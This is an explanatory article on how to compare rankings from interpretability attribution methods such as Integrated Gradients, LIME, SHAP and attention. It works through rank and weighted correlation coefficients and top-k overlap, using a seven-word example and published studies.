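# How to measure agreement between interpretability methods that disagree in the tails

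## Attribution rankings and the meaning of disagreement in the tail

An attribution method scores the parts of a machine-learning model's input by how much each contributed to a particular output. If a model classifies a film review as positive, the method gives each word in the review a score. Other methods score the model's training documents or its internal components. Developers and auditors use the scores to check what a model relied on and whether it should have.

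Two attribution methods applied to the same output often agree about the few items that matter most but order the rest quite differently. It isn't obvious whether this counts as agreement. For the same two lists, the top few items can match perfectly while the correlation over all the items is negative.

### From scores to a ranking

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution formally. Given a model $F$, an input $x$ with $n$ features, and a baseline input $x'$, an attribution is a list of $n$ numbers, where $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the output $F(x)$ relative to the baseline. The baseline represents the absence of the features; for an image model it might be a black image. The definition includes a baseline because people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened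 without the cause.

The definition leaves open what "contribution" means, and not every method uses an explicit baseline. Five common ways of getting the numbers are:

- The gradient is the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so it measures how fast the output would change if that feature changed slightly.
- Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input: $a_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$.
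- LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the model on many copies of the input with random words missing, fits a simple linear model to the results (copies closer to the original count more), and keeps the coefficients of at most $K$ words.
- SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), reveals the features one at a time, records how much the expected prediction changes with each, and averages each feature's change over all possible orders.
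- Attention weights are part of the model itself: a model with attention forms a weighted average of its internal representations of the words, and people often read the weights, which sum to one, as importance scores.

These procedures compute different things, so they can disagree even when each computation is exact. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example with two variables. Let the output be the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, the baseline $(0, 0)$ and the input $(1, 3)$, so that the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients ranks $x_1$ first and assigns it the whole rise, because $x_1$ is the smaller variable all along the line from baseline to input and so only its changes affect the output. SHAP averages over the orders in which the variables can be changed, and it produces a tie, with 1/2 assigned to each. Changing either variable alone leaves the minimum at 0, so the variable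 changed second gets all the credit, and each is second in half the orders. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

Attribution rankings usually sort features by the absolute value of their scores. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, note that an explanation's top features are typically chosen by the magnitude of their scores, not their sign. This convention strongly affects which features end up at the bottom of the list. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that diagnoses flu, in which sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Sorting by signed score would put "no fatigue" at the very bottom, below symptoms that made no difference. Sorting by magnitude ranks it by the strength of its influence and leaves the features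 with the least influence in either direction at the bottom.

Ranking discards the distances between scores. Researchers usually accept this loss because different methods give scores in different units, and ranks at least put them on the same scale. LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction. Of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 thought that the raw values of different methods were not directly comparable.

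### Why researchers compare methods with each other

Outside artificial settings, we can't test an attribution method by comparing its ranking with the true one, because the true ranking is unknown. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, list this as the first limitation of their work on text models, and Krishna and colleagues make the same point about real-world applications generally.

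Common sense is a poor way to judge whether an explanation is right. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. For one post, LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The explanation was probably right even though these words have nothing to do with either topic, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had probably learned a spurious correlation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that it is generally hard to separate a model's errors from those of the method that explains it.

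Some tests can partly check an attribution ranking. One is to delete the highest-scoring words and measure how far the model's confidence drops, though the drop is hard to interpret if the remaining text is unlike anything in the training data, as it may be. Another is to plant an artificial trigger word in the training data, so that the model comes to rely on it, and check whether a method finds it. This test comes closest to having a known answer, but as Jukić and colleagues point out, it reveals the true importance of only the few inserted words, not the relative importance of the others. It can therefore check the top of the ranking but not the order of the ordinary words.

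This is why researchers compare methods with each other instead. Jukić and colleagues call this practice "evaluation-by-agreement", in which an explanation gains credibility when several methods produce it. They take disagreement seriously because, they argue, a trained model can have only one importance ranking for a given decision, so if two methods rank the words differently, at least one must be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents what the model relied on.

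The premise is open to doubt. In the two-variable case above, there is one function and one input, both fully known, and still no single ranking that everyone has to accept. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, argues that asking which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own choices, such as the baseline and what it means for a feature to be absent. On this view, two methods can disagree simply because they measured different things. People on both sides still need a way to tell how much two rankings disagree, and where.

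### A seven-word example

Jukić and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a toy example. A model classifies the sentiment of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great", and two imaginary attribution methods, A and B, score the sentence's seven words.

| Word | Score from A | Score from B | Rank in A | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | .01 | .06 | 7 | 2 |
| old | .02 | .05 | 6 | 3 |
| Japanese | .03 | .04 | 5 | 4 |
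| movie | .04 | .03 | 4 | 5 |
| Rashomon | .05 | .02 | 3 | 6 |
| is | .06 | .01 | 2 | 7 |
| great | 1.00 | .80 | 1 | 1 |

Both methods put "great" first, and everything after it comes in exactly the opposite order. Do A and B agree?

There is a good case that the two methods agree. "Great" receives about 83% of the total score from A and 79% from B, and the other six words together receive .21 from each. None of those six words differs by more than .05 between the methods. The largest gap in the table is the .20 on "great", the only word the two methods rank the same. Someone who wants to know why the model classified the sentence as positive gets the same answer from both methods.

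But suppose an auditor suspects that the model has memorised the reputations of famous films, and wants to know whether the title made any difference. A ranks "Rashomon" third, behind only "great" and "is", while B ranks it second to last. The methods disagree about the title if the auditor trusts the order, but not if the auditor treats scores of .02 and .05 as both negligible. The right reading depends on whether differences of a few hundredths reflect anything about the model, and the table doesn't show that.

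### Head and tail

The head of an attribution ranking is its few highest-ranked items, and the tail is the many low-ranked items below them. In the example, the head is clearly the single word "great", because of the drop from 1.00 to .06 after it. Many rankings have no such drop, so the reader has to choose where the head ends. The data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed typically looked at the top five to ten features. LIME makes the choice part of the method by giving weight to only $K$ words, which leaves the rest with no order among themselves.

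People also use "tail" to mean small scores, which only sometimes coincide with low ranks. Jukić and colleagues use it this way when they write of words "in the tail of the saliency distribution" (saliency means importance). In their example, the words with low ranks also have small scores, so the distinction makes no difference. It matters when the scores are close together. For example, seven words might score .50, .49, .48, .47, .46, .45 and .44. The last word has the lowest rank, but its score is 88% of the highest one, so it would be a mistake to dismiss it as irrelevant. If a second method gives the same seven scores in reverse order, the two rankings are exact opposites, although no word's score differs by more than .06 between the methods.

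A word can also rank high with a small score. Method A ranks "is" second of seven, with a score about one seventeenth that of "great". If the head is defined as the top two words, it contains "great" and "is" for A but "great" and "The" for B, and the second place is noise or close to it in both. A statistic computed from ranks alone cannot distinguish the steep list from the flat one, because it uses only the order of the seven words.

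Near-ties also occur outside toy cases. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which compares methods for scoring the columns of relational databases, notes that its scores may be practically identical without being exactly tied. Two of the approximations it examines agree strongly on the highest-ranked columns, but their rankings often diverge as the comparison includes more of the list.

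Finally, "tail" can refer to unusual inputs on which two methods that normally agree give different results. Averages over a test set can hide these inputs. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, they found several defendants for whom the two methods' rankings were negatively correlated. Such inputs may also be easy for the model. Jukić and colleagues expected methods to agree best on texts that the model learned easily, but found better agreement on texts where its predictions wavered. Whichever statistic one uses, finding these cases requires checking how agreement varies from input to input. The puzzle of the seven words concerns low ranks and small scores within a single input.

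### How the question arose

By the late 2010s, papers on language processing commonly displayed attention weights as heatmaps over a text, implying that the highlighted words explained the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if this were so, the weights should correlate with other measures of importance. They compared the weights with the absolute value of the gradient, and with the change in the output after deleting each word in turn. They used Kendall's tau, a coefficient from −1 to 1 that measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. For the recurrent networks they mainly studied, they found mostly weak correlations.

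They also noted that a text may contain many irrelevant words, whose order is more or less arbitrary, and that these add noise to a coefficient computed over every word. The texts were long enough for this to matter. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens (roughly, words) and the hospital discharge summaries in one task averaged 1,858, so a head of ten tokens would leave about 94% of a typical review and over 99% of a typical summary in the tail.

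Jain and Wallace answered their own objection by arguing that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and word deletion just as much, yet that correlation was generally considerably higher. This is a reasonable argument that noise isn't the whole explanation. It doesn't show how well attention and gradients agree about the words that matter, and they conceded that agreement might be strong "for the top-k features only". They wrote that measuring this would be difficult because it would require choosing $k$ and then correlating two sets that are not identical. The ten words with the most attention may not be the ten with the largest gradients, and an ordinary rank correlation needs the same items in both lists.

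The debate that followed was at first more about attention than about measurement. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, examined the premise that attention is a valid explanation only if it correlates well with other measures. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, widened the comparison to LIME, Integrated Gradients and several relatives of SHAP, and found that in most cases these did not agree with one another either, so it was hard to blame the disagreement on attention alone. Krishna and colleagues named the wider phenomenon the "disagreement problem", and 21 of their 25 interviewees said they had often run into it at work. Jukić and colleagues attributed part of the problem to Kendall's tau, which can fall a great deal when words in the tail trade places, even when both methods have correctly separated the important words from the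 unimportant ones.

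## Correlation over the whole ranking

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of items at a time. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item first and discordant if they don't. For $n$ items without ties, with $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. If $p$ is the probability that a randomly chosen pair of items has the same order in both lists, then $\tau = 2p - 1$ (Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson, 2008, *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*). A tau of 0.4 therefore means that 70% of pairs have the same order in both lists.

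The seven words about *Rashomon* form 21 pairs. The six pairs that include "great" are concordant, and the remaining 15 are discordant because methods A and B rank the other six words in opposite orders. Tau is therefore $(6 - 15)/21 = -0.43$.

Spearman's rho uses the distance each item moves between the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item $i$, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

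"The" and "is" each move five places, "old" and "Rashomon" three, "Japanese" and "movie" one, and "great" stays in place. The squares of these moves add up to 70, so $\rho = 1 - 420/336 = -0.25$.

Pearson's r works on the scores. Writing $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the scores from the two methods and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ for their means,

$$r = \frac{\sum (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum (a_i - \bar a)^2 \sum (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

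Spearman's rho is Pearson's r computed on ranks. On the scores of A and B, r is 0.99. Depending on the coefficient, the two methods agree almost perfectly or disagree more often than not.

### How a long tail decides the coefficient

Kendall's tau gives every pair the same weight, and in a long list most pairs lie entirely in the tail. With $n$ items and a head of $h$, the share of such pairs is

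$$s = \frac{(n-h)(n-h-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

For the seven words with a head of one, $s$ is 15/21, or 71%. With a head of ten words, $s$ is 89% for a film review of 179 tokens and 99% for a hospital discharge summary of 1,858 tokens. These are the average lengths in two of the datasets Jain and Wallace used.

Suppose two methods pick the same ten head words and put them in the same order. Every pair that includes a head word is then concordant, and

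$$\tau = (1 - s) + s\,\tau_{\text{tail}},$$

where $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ is Kendall's tau over the tail alone. If the two orders of the tail are unrelated, tau averages 0.11 for the review and 0.01 for the discharge summary. A researcher who saw those values would probably report that the methods have next to nothing in common, although they agree completely on the ten words that most readers would look at.

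Agreement at the bottom of a ranking can also hide disagreement at the top. Yilmaz and colleagues describe a case from TREC 8, a comparative evaluation of search systems, where a simplified scoring method that judged only the first document each system returned had a tau of 0.73 with the full evaluation. Tau was −0.38 among the ten best systems and 0.96 among the ten worst. Anyone using the simplified scores to find the best system would have done badly, and the overall tau did not show this.

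### The experiments on attention and attribution

Jain and Wallace trained models to classify texts ranging from single sentences to discharge summaries, to answer questions, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their main model was a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so its representation of each word also carries information about the surrounding words. The average tau between attention and gradients ran from 0.08 on newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey to 0.47 on one class of discharge summaries. Between attention and word deletion, it ran from 0.05 to 0.44.

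On the film reviews, the correlation for gradients averaged 0.37 and was significantly different from zero in nearly every review. This significance means little, because even a weak correlation becomes significant when the text is long enough, as Jain and Wallace point out.

For a review of average length, we can infer very little about the important words from a coefficient of 0.37. The formula above gives 0.37 if the methods agree perfectly on the ten head words and have a tau of 0.29 over the tail. It also gives 0.37 if tau over the tail is 0.54 and every pair with a head word is discordant, so that the ten words with the most attention have the ten smallest gradients.

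This limits Jain and Wallace's replies to the objection about noise from irrelevant words. Besides comparing gradients with deletion, they ran the same test on a much simpler model that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average. Its tau between attention and gradients was about 0.65 on the film reviews, and ranged from 0.48 to 0.84 across all the datasets. The texts were the same, so their length alone can't explain the low values for the LSTM. But a tau of 0.65 on a long review requires substantial agreement in the tail, so the gap in tau between the two models mostly reflects how they treat minor words. It doesn't show whether attention and gradients rank the same ten words highest in an LSTM.

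In the second half of their paper, Jain and Wallace used a statistic with nearly the opposite emphasis, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It treats each set of weights as a probability distribution and runs from 0 to 0.69, and words with little weight hardly affect it. They used it to search for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the model's output almost unchanged. If the scores of A and B are rescaled to add up to one, their divergence is about 0.03, so by this measure they are nearly identical.

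Two years later, *Order in the Court* extended the comparison to five attribution methods and two models, the bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT (a small transformer). The five methods were LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which scores a word by how far the network's activations differ from those on a baseline input) and two approximations to SHAP (Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP). Each average covered 500 test inputs, and the researchers trained every model three times. *Order in the Court* reports a mean tau of 0.43 between methods on the LSTM and 0.11 on DistilBERT, leaving out pairs of methods that share most of their algorithm. Attention had a mean tau of 0.17 with the other methods over both models.

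*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), the longer version of the study, includes an example that makes these averages harder to interpret. DistilBERT classified the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", and the researchers drew a heatmap for each of the five methods and for attention. The six heatmaps look fairly similar, and all but the one for Integrated Gradients highlight "technically", yet the average tau between them is 0.01. The sentence is short and the similarity is judged only by eye, but the example shows that explanations with a tau near zero can still look similar to a reader. Partly for this reason, and partly because they doubted that a single ideal ranking exists, Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention as an explanation.

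Jukić and colleagues drew a different lesson, which was to keep measuring agreement but change the coefficient. They ran four of the five methods (LIME was too slow) on an LSTM and on DistilBERT, used the whole test sets of four datasets, and averaged over five training runs. Pearson's r was higher than tau for every pair of methods, except that DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP matched perfectly on the LSTM by either measure. Some of the results were:

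| Model and dataset | Pair of methods | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | .28 | .60 |
| LSTM, film reviews | Grad-SHAP, Integrated Gradients | .68 | .94 |
| LSTM, subjective or objective sentences | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | .43 | .64 |
| LSTM, types of question | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | .15 | .33 |
| DistilBERT, film reviews | DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients | .13 | .27 |

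Jukić and colleagues take the higher values of r as a sign that tau had penalized small differences between words of about equal importance. But part of the gap would exist regardless of the tails, because the two coefficients use different scales and r is usually higher on the same data. If two methods' scores followed a joint normal distribution, r would equal $\sin(\pi\tau/2)$, so a tau of 0.43 would correspond to an r of 0.63, close to the 0.64 in the table. For the film reviews on the LSTM, the same conversion turns 0.28 into 0.43, well below the observed 0.60, so the concentration of scores on a few words may account for the rest of the gap there. The conversion is only a rough guide because attribution scores aren't normally distributed. Still, an r higher than tau is weak evidence that the methods agree better than tau indicated.

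The choice of coefficient also affects the overall verdict less than one might expect. Neely and colleagues report in a footnote that Spearman and Pearson correlations gave similar results to their main measure. On DistilBERT, this can be consistent with Jukić and colleagues' findings, though the two seem to conflict, because an r of 0.27 is about twice a tau of 0.13 but both are low.

For DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients on an LSTM trained on the film reviews, Neely and colleagues found a tau of 0.73, while Jukić and colleagues found 0.28. The teams started from different word embeddings (the numerical vectors that represent words), and only the 2022 study dropped reviews longer than 240 tokens. It isn't clear that either difference explains the gap, but the experimental set-up changed the result more than the switch from tau to r did.

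Jukić and colleagues then tried to raise agreement by changing how they trained the models. They suspected that methods disagree when a network's representations of different words become too similar. "Conicity" pushes these representations apart, and "tying" keeps each one close to the embedding of its own word. Both raised the average agreement in most cases. On the question dataset, conicity raised the LSTM's tau from 0.37 to 0.77 and its r from 0.52 to 0.98. On the film reviews, whether conicity improved agreement depends on the coefficient, because tau rose from 0.47 to 0.52 while r fell from 0.72 to 0.64.

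All of these models are far smaller than current ones, so the specific values are now mainly of historical interest, but the coefficients behave the same way regardless of model size.

### Is Pearson's r a better choice?

The argument for r is that agreement should mean giving similar scores to the same words. If two methods both score a word near zero, it shouldn't matter which scores it slightly higher. A difference of .01 can move a word a whole place in the ranking but has little effect on r. Jukić and colleagues also note that ranks are unstable when the highest scores are close together.

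In the example, however, the 0.99 comes entirely from "great". Without that word, r over the remaining six is exactly −1, because B's scores are A's scores in reverse. Pearson's r measures each score against the spread of its own list, and "great" creates nearly all of the spread in the full example. If a list has no such word, r can be as low as tau. For the flat list of scores from .50 down to .44 and its reversal, both are −1. So r doesn't solve the problem of close scores at the top, because it discounts them only when something else in the list is much larger.

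A dominant word can also hide a disagreement that matters. If A gave "Rashomon" a score of .25 (a quarter of its score for "great") instead of .05, and B still gave it .02, an auditor who suspects that the model relies on the titles of famous films would have a real conflict to investigate. Yet Pearson's r would fall only from 0.99 to 0.96, and Kendall's tau would rise from −0.43 to −0.33, because A would now rank "Rashomon" above "is", as B does.

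A more basic objection is that r uses raw scores, which nearly all of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed thought were not comparable across methods. The usual reply is that the methods don't have to share a unit or a zero point, because linear rescaling, such as multiplying all of B's scores by 1,000 or adding 5 to each, doesn't change r.

This answers only part of the objection, because methods can also differ in ways that are not linear. Attention weights, for example, come from an exponential function that stretches the gaps between high values, and gradients don't. A transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves Kendall's tau unchanged but can change r. Taking the logarithm of every score in the example lowers r from 0.99 to 0.66, though the model is the same and there is no obvious reason to prefer the original scale. *Standardization of Weighted Ranking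 Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) gives inconsistencies between numbers from different sources as one reason for using ranks. Another reason is that r typically varies more from sample to sample than rho does when a variable has a few extreme values, as attribution scores often do.

Some studies instead use cosine similarity, which is Pearson's r without subtracting the means. It needs even more caution because it can't be negative when all the scores are positive. A and B order the six words other than "great" in exactly opposite ways, but their cosine similarity on those words is still 0.62. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compared attention weights in an image model with two gradient-based methods on 10,000 test images. For most images, tau was about 0.05 and cosine similarity was above 0.7. The study sensibly treated both values as signs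 of weak consistency.

### Coefficients that weight the top

Information retrieval researchers faced the same problem earlier, because people who use search engines rarely look past the first results. One approach still compares pairs but gives more weight to those near the top.

Yilmaz and colleagues start with two rankings of eight search systems whose correct order is 1 to 8. One ranking scrambles the first four systems (4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8) and the other scrambles the last four (1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6). Each has five discordant pairs, so tau is 0.64 for both, although the second ranking is much more useful for finding the best system.

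Their alternative, tau-AP, takes its name from average precision, a common measure of search quality. Pick any item except the first at random, then pick at random one of the items above it, and check whether the other ranking has the two in the same order. If $C(i)$ is the number of items above rank $i$ that are in the correct order relative to the item at rank $i$, then

$$\tau_{AP} = \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{C(i)}{i-1} - 1.$$

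Dividing by $i - 1$ gives more weight to the top of the ranking. An item in second place has one item above it, so that pair decides its whole contribution, whereas an item in hundredth place has the same contribution spread over 99 pairs. Tau-AP is 0.24 for the evaluation that scrambles the top four systems and 0.77 for the one that scrambles the bottom four.

In the seven-word example, every word below "great" is in the right order relative to "great" and in the wrong order relative to every other word above it. So $C(i)$ is always 1, the sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45$, and $\tau_{AP} = 2(2.45)/6 - 1 = -0.18$. This is higher than tau but still negative.

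Yilmaz and colleagues prove that tau-AP and tau are equal in expectation if errors are spread evenly over the list. If tau-AP is clearly higher, as it is here, the disagreement is concentrated lower down. Tau-AP treats one list as the correct one, so swapping the lists can change the result. Yilmaz and colleagues therefore also describe a symmetric version. In the example, both directions give −0.18.

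*A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (Vigna, 2014) generalises the idea by giving each pair of items a weight $w(i,j)$. Without ties, the coefficient is the weight of the concordant pairs minus the weight of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight. Vigna prefers an additive hyperbolic weighting, in which an item at rank $k$ contributes $1/k$ and a pair's weight is the sum of its two items' contributions. Since the two lists rank the items differently, one calculates the coefficient with each list's ranks and averages the two results.

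For the seven words, the six pairs with "great" have a total weight of 7.59 and the fifteen tail pairs have 7.96. The coefficient is therefore $(7.59 - 7.96)/15.56 = -0.02$. Both lists give the same value, so the average is also −0.02.

That value depends heavily on the choice of weights, as the same example shows:

| Weight of a pair with ranks $i$ and $j$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1 (Kendall's tau) | −0.43 |
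| $1/i + 1/j$ | −0.02 |
| $1/i \times 1/j$ | 0.22 |
| $1/i^2 + 1/j^2$ | 0.44 |

All of these except the first are reasonable ways to say that the top matters more, and they don't even agree on the sign.

Vigna gives reasons for the choice. Multiplying the contributions would give almost no weight to a swap between the first and last items in a long list, which is about the worst error possible. Squaring the contributions makes the tail's weight fall too quickly. The evidence comes mainly from a graph of English Wikipedia with about four million pages, where several scores measure how central a page is. Two of these scores are the number of incoming links and PageRank, which also depends on where the links come from. Their top 20 pages are nearly the same, but tau over all pages is only 0.75. Among pages with just one or two incoming links it drops to 0.31, so much of the disagreement comes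 from pages with very few links to them. With hyperbolic weights, the coefficient over the whole graph is 0.95. Logarithmic weights, which decline more slowly, give 0.76, almost the same as tau. Quadratic weights give 1.00 for this pair and for nearly every other pair of sensible scores.

The Wikipedia data also include the reverse case. Closeness ranks obscure, nearly isolated pages at the very top, while harmonic centrality, a related score, ranks the United States and the United Kingdom there. Tau between the two is 0.92 because they agree on most of the graph, but the hyperbolic coefficient is 0.28. This is reasonably good evidence that hyperbolic weights suit very long lists, at least if inspecting the top 20 is a reliable standard, but it doesn't show that they suit a seven-word sentence.

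Unlike the original tau-AP, Vigna's coefficient allows ties, which matter for attribution because LIME leaves most words without a score. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator, and the denominator shrinks accordingly. For example, if an auditor treats scores below .10 as negligible and sets them to zero, six of the seven words tie in both lists. Only the six pairs that include "great" remain, and tau rises from −0.43 to 1.

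Weights can also come from somewhere other than the ranks. Kumar and Vassilvitskii (2010), in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*, define a version of Kendall's tau as a distance, which is zero for identical rankings and grows with each discordant pair. The cost of a pair can depend on three things:

- how important the two items are
- where in the list the swap occurs
- how similar the items are to each other

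Importance in search results means relevance to the query, but attribution has no independent measure of importance, so one method's scores can be used instead. If each discordant pair of words adds the product of their two scores from A to the distance between A and B, that distance is .0175, about 8% of the maximum of .2275. This is much closer to the impression a person gets from the table of scores than the correlation of −0.43 is, though it treats A's scores as the measure of importance.

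Taking similarity into account could be useful for text too. If a review contains both "great" and "excellent", one method may give most of the credit to "great" and another to "excellent", which might not be worth counting as a serious disagreement. Kumar and Vassilvitskii had near-duplicate search results in mind, where swapping two copies of the same page should add almost nothing to the measured disagreement.

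*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) used a Kendall coefficient weighted by attention scores to compare attention with how much information the model's internal representations carried about its output. It found values of 0.80 to 0.88 for three combinations of model and attention mechanism. These values are much higher than those from 2019, but they compare averages over the whole test set (the average highest attention score, the average second highest, and so on), which smooths out disagreements on individual texts. *Pearson Rank* (Gao, Bagdouri and Oard, 2016) proposed a coefficient that gives extra weight to the top of the ranking and is also sensitive to the gaps between scores.

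### Where zero lies

Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho average zero for unrelated rankings because reversing one ranking flips the coefficient's sign. Weights can break this symmetry. Lombardo studies coefficients that give each item a single weight based on its ranks in both lists, such as the average of $1/k$ across the two lists, where $k$ is the item's rank, and then weight each pair by the product of its two items' weights. These coefficients average below zero for unrelated rankings.

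The reason is clearest at the top, where two unrelated rankings usually have different items in first place. Both items get a large weight because each is first in one ranking, and they always form a discordant pair because the two rankings put them in opposite order. The pairs with large weights therefore include a disproportionate number of discordant ones.

With weights based on $1/k$, the average correlation between unrelated rankings of seven items is −0.09, and it falls further as the list grows. Lombardo compared a ranking of films by average rating with a random ranking of the same films and got −0.28. A steeper weighting, $1/(k+1)^2$, gave −0.53, which most people would read as strong disagreement. The proposed correction is an increasing function that leaves −1 and 1 unchanged and moves the average for unrelated rankings to zero. After the correction, the two values for the random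 ranking were 0.00 and 0.02. For a ranking based on later and simpler ratings of the same films, the correction raised the value under the steeper weights by about as much, from 0.16 to 0.70.

For the seven words, the version with $1/k$ gives 0.20 before correction, which is further from the average for unrelated lists than from zero.

Lombardo counts Vigna's coefficient among those that the general formula covers, but the shift doesn't affect it in the form described above. Each half of Vigna's average takes its weights from only one list. If the other list is random, each pair is equally likely to be concordant or discordant whatever its weight, so the expected value is zero. The same argument applies to tau-AP. A report of a "weighted tau" should therefore specify how the weights combine the two lists, because coefficients with that name can have different expected values for random rankings.

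### The need for identical items

All of these weightings still require both lists to contain the same items, the requirement that troubled Jain and Wallace. A pair can be concordant or discordant only if both rankings order it. Kumar and Vassilvitskii define their distances on two orderings of one fixed set, and Vigna's coefficient takes two scores for every item.

Two methods that score every word of the same text meet the requirement automatically. It becomes a problem when each method reports only its top words, or when an auditor keeps the top ten from each list to remove the tail. Yilmaz and colleagues handle unshared items by calculating tau-AP on the common items only, but for short lists this discards most of the disagreement. If two top-ten lists share only two words, and those two are in the same order, tau-AP is 1.

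## Comparing only the top features

We can compare two top-ten lists by the share of words they have in common, counting a word that appears in only one list as disagreement. This share is easy to calculate, doesn't require the lists to contain the same words, and fits the way people tend to read attributions.

### What practitioners compare

Krishna and colleagues based their measures of disagreement on half-hour interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. All of them used methods such as LIME, SHAP and gradients at work, and 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction. Asked when two explanations disagree, they gave four main answers:

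- The top features differ. For 21 of them (84%), the set of top features was "the most critical piece of information" they relied on.
- The signs of the top features differ (19 people, or 76%). One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.
- The top features come in a different order (18 people, or 72%).
- Particular features of interest come in a different order (16 people, or 64%). One often checked whether salary mattered more than credit score in loan approvals.

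Differences in raw scores didn't count for the 96% who considered them not comparable.

The interviews are good evidence of what these users look at, but the users may need to look at more. Someone who reads only the top five to ten features cannot notice a conflict over the fifteenth. Krishna and colleagues report in the 2024 journal version of the study that when practitioners do notice a conflict, they often resolve it with ad hoc heuristics.

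Krishna and colleagues turned the four answers into six metrics. Let $T_k(A)$ be the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores under method A. Feature agreement is

$$\frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k},$$

which is the same as top-k overlap, or the agreement at depth $k$. The other five are:

- Rank agreement is the share of the $k$ features that are in both sets and have the same rank in both lists.
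- Sign agreement is the share that are in both sets and have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same rank and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's rho over a set of features that the user chooses.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs in the chosen set that both methods put in the same order.

The last two are useful to an auditor with a specific question. In the seven-word example, methods A and B both rank "great" above "Rashomon", so pairwise agreement is 1 for that pair. It is 0 for "Rashomon" and "old".

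Another common measure of overlap is the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set. If $a$ is the agreement at depth $k$, the Jaccard similarity is $a/(2-a)$. The two measures contain the same information, but the Jaccard similarity is lower except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Two top-ten lists with five features in common have an agreement of .50 and a Jaccard similarity of .33, so anyone reporting "top-ten similarity" should specify which measure they used.

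### The verdict depends on k

For the seven words about *Rashomon*, the depth of the comparison changes the answer completely:

| Depth | Words in both top lists | Agreement | Jaccard | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | great | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | great | .50 | .33 | .50 |
| 3 | great | .33 | .20 | .33 |
| 4 | great | .25 | .14 | .25 |
| 5 | great, movie, Japanese | .60 | .43 | .20 |
| 6 | all except "The" and "is" | .83 | .71 | .17 |
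| 7 | all | 1 | 1 | .14 |

A researcher who chose $k = 1$ would report perfect agreement, and one who chose $k = 4$ would report that three quarters of the top words differ.

We can learn very little about the methods from the rise after depth 4. At depth 7 agreement has to be 1, because both lists contain the same seven words. Just before that, too few words are left out for the two sets to differ much. Two sets of $k$ features out of $n$ share at least $2k - n$ features, so agreement can't be zero once $k$ is more than half of $n$. Even unrelated rankings have an average agreement of $k/n$.

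The hard cut at $k$ also produces odd results. Suppose two methods rank 20 words identically, except that they swap the fifth and sixth. Agreement at depth 5 is .80, but at every other depth it is 1. If the methods instead swap the sixth word with the twentieth, which is a much larger change, agreement at depth 5 is still 1. It is also 1 if the methods rank the same five words first but in opposite orders. The statistic gives equal weight to ranks one to five and no weight to lower ranks. When the fifth and sixth scores are almost tied, a negligible difference in score can lower agreement by .20.

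### Results on tables, text and images

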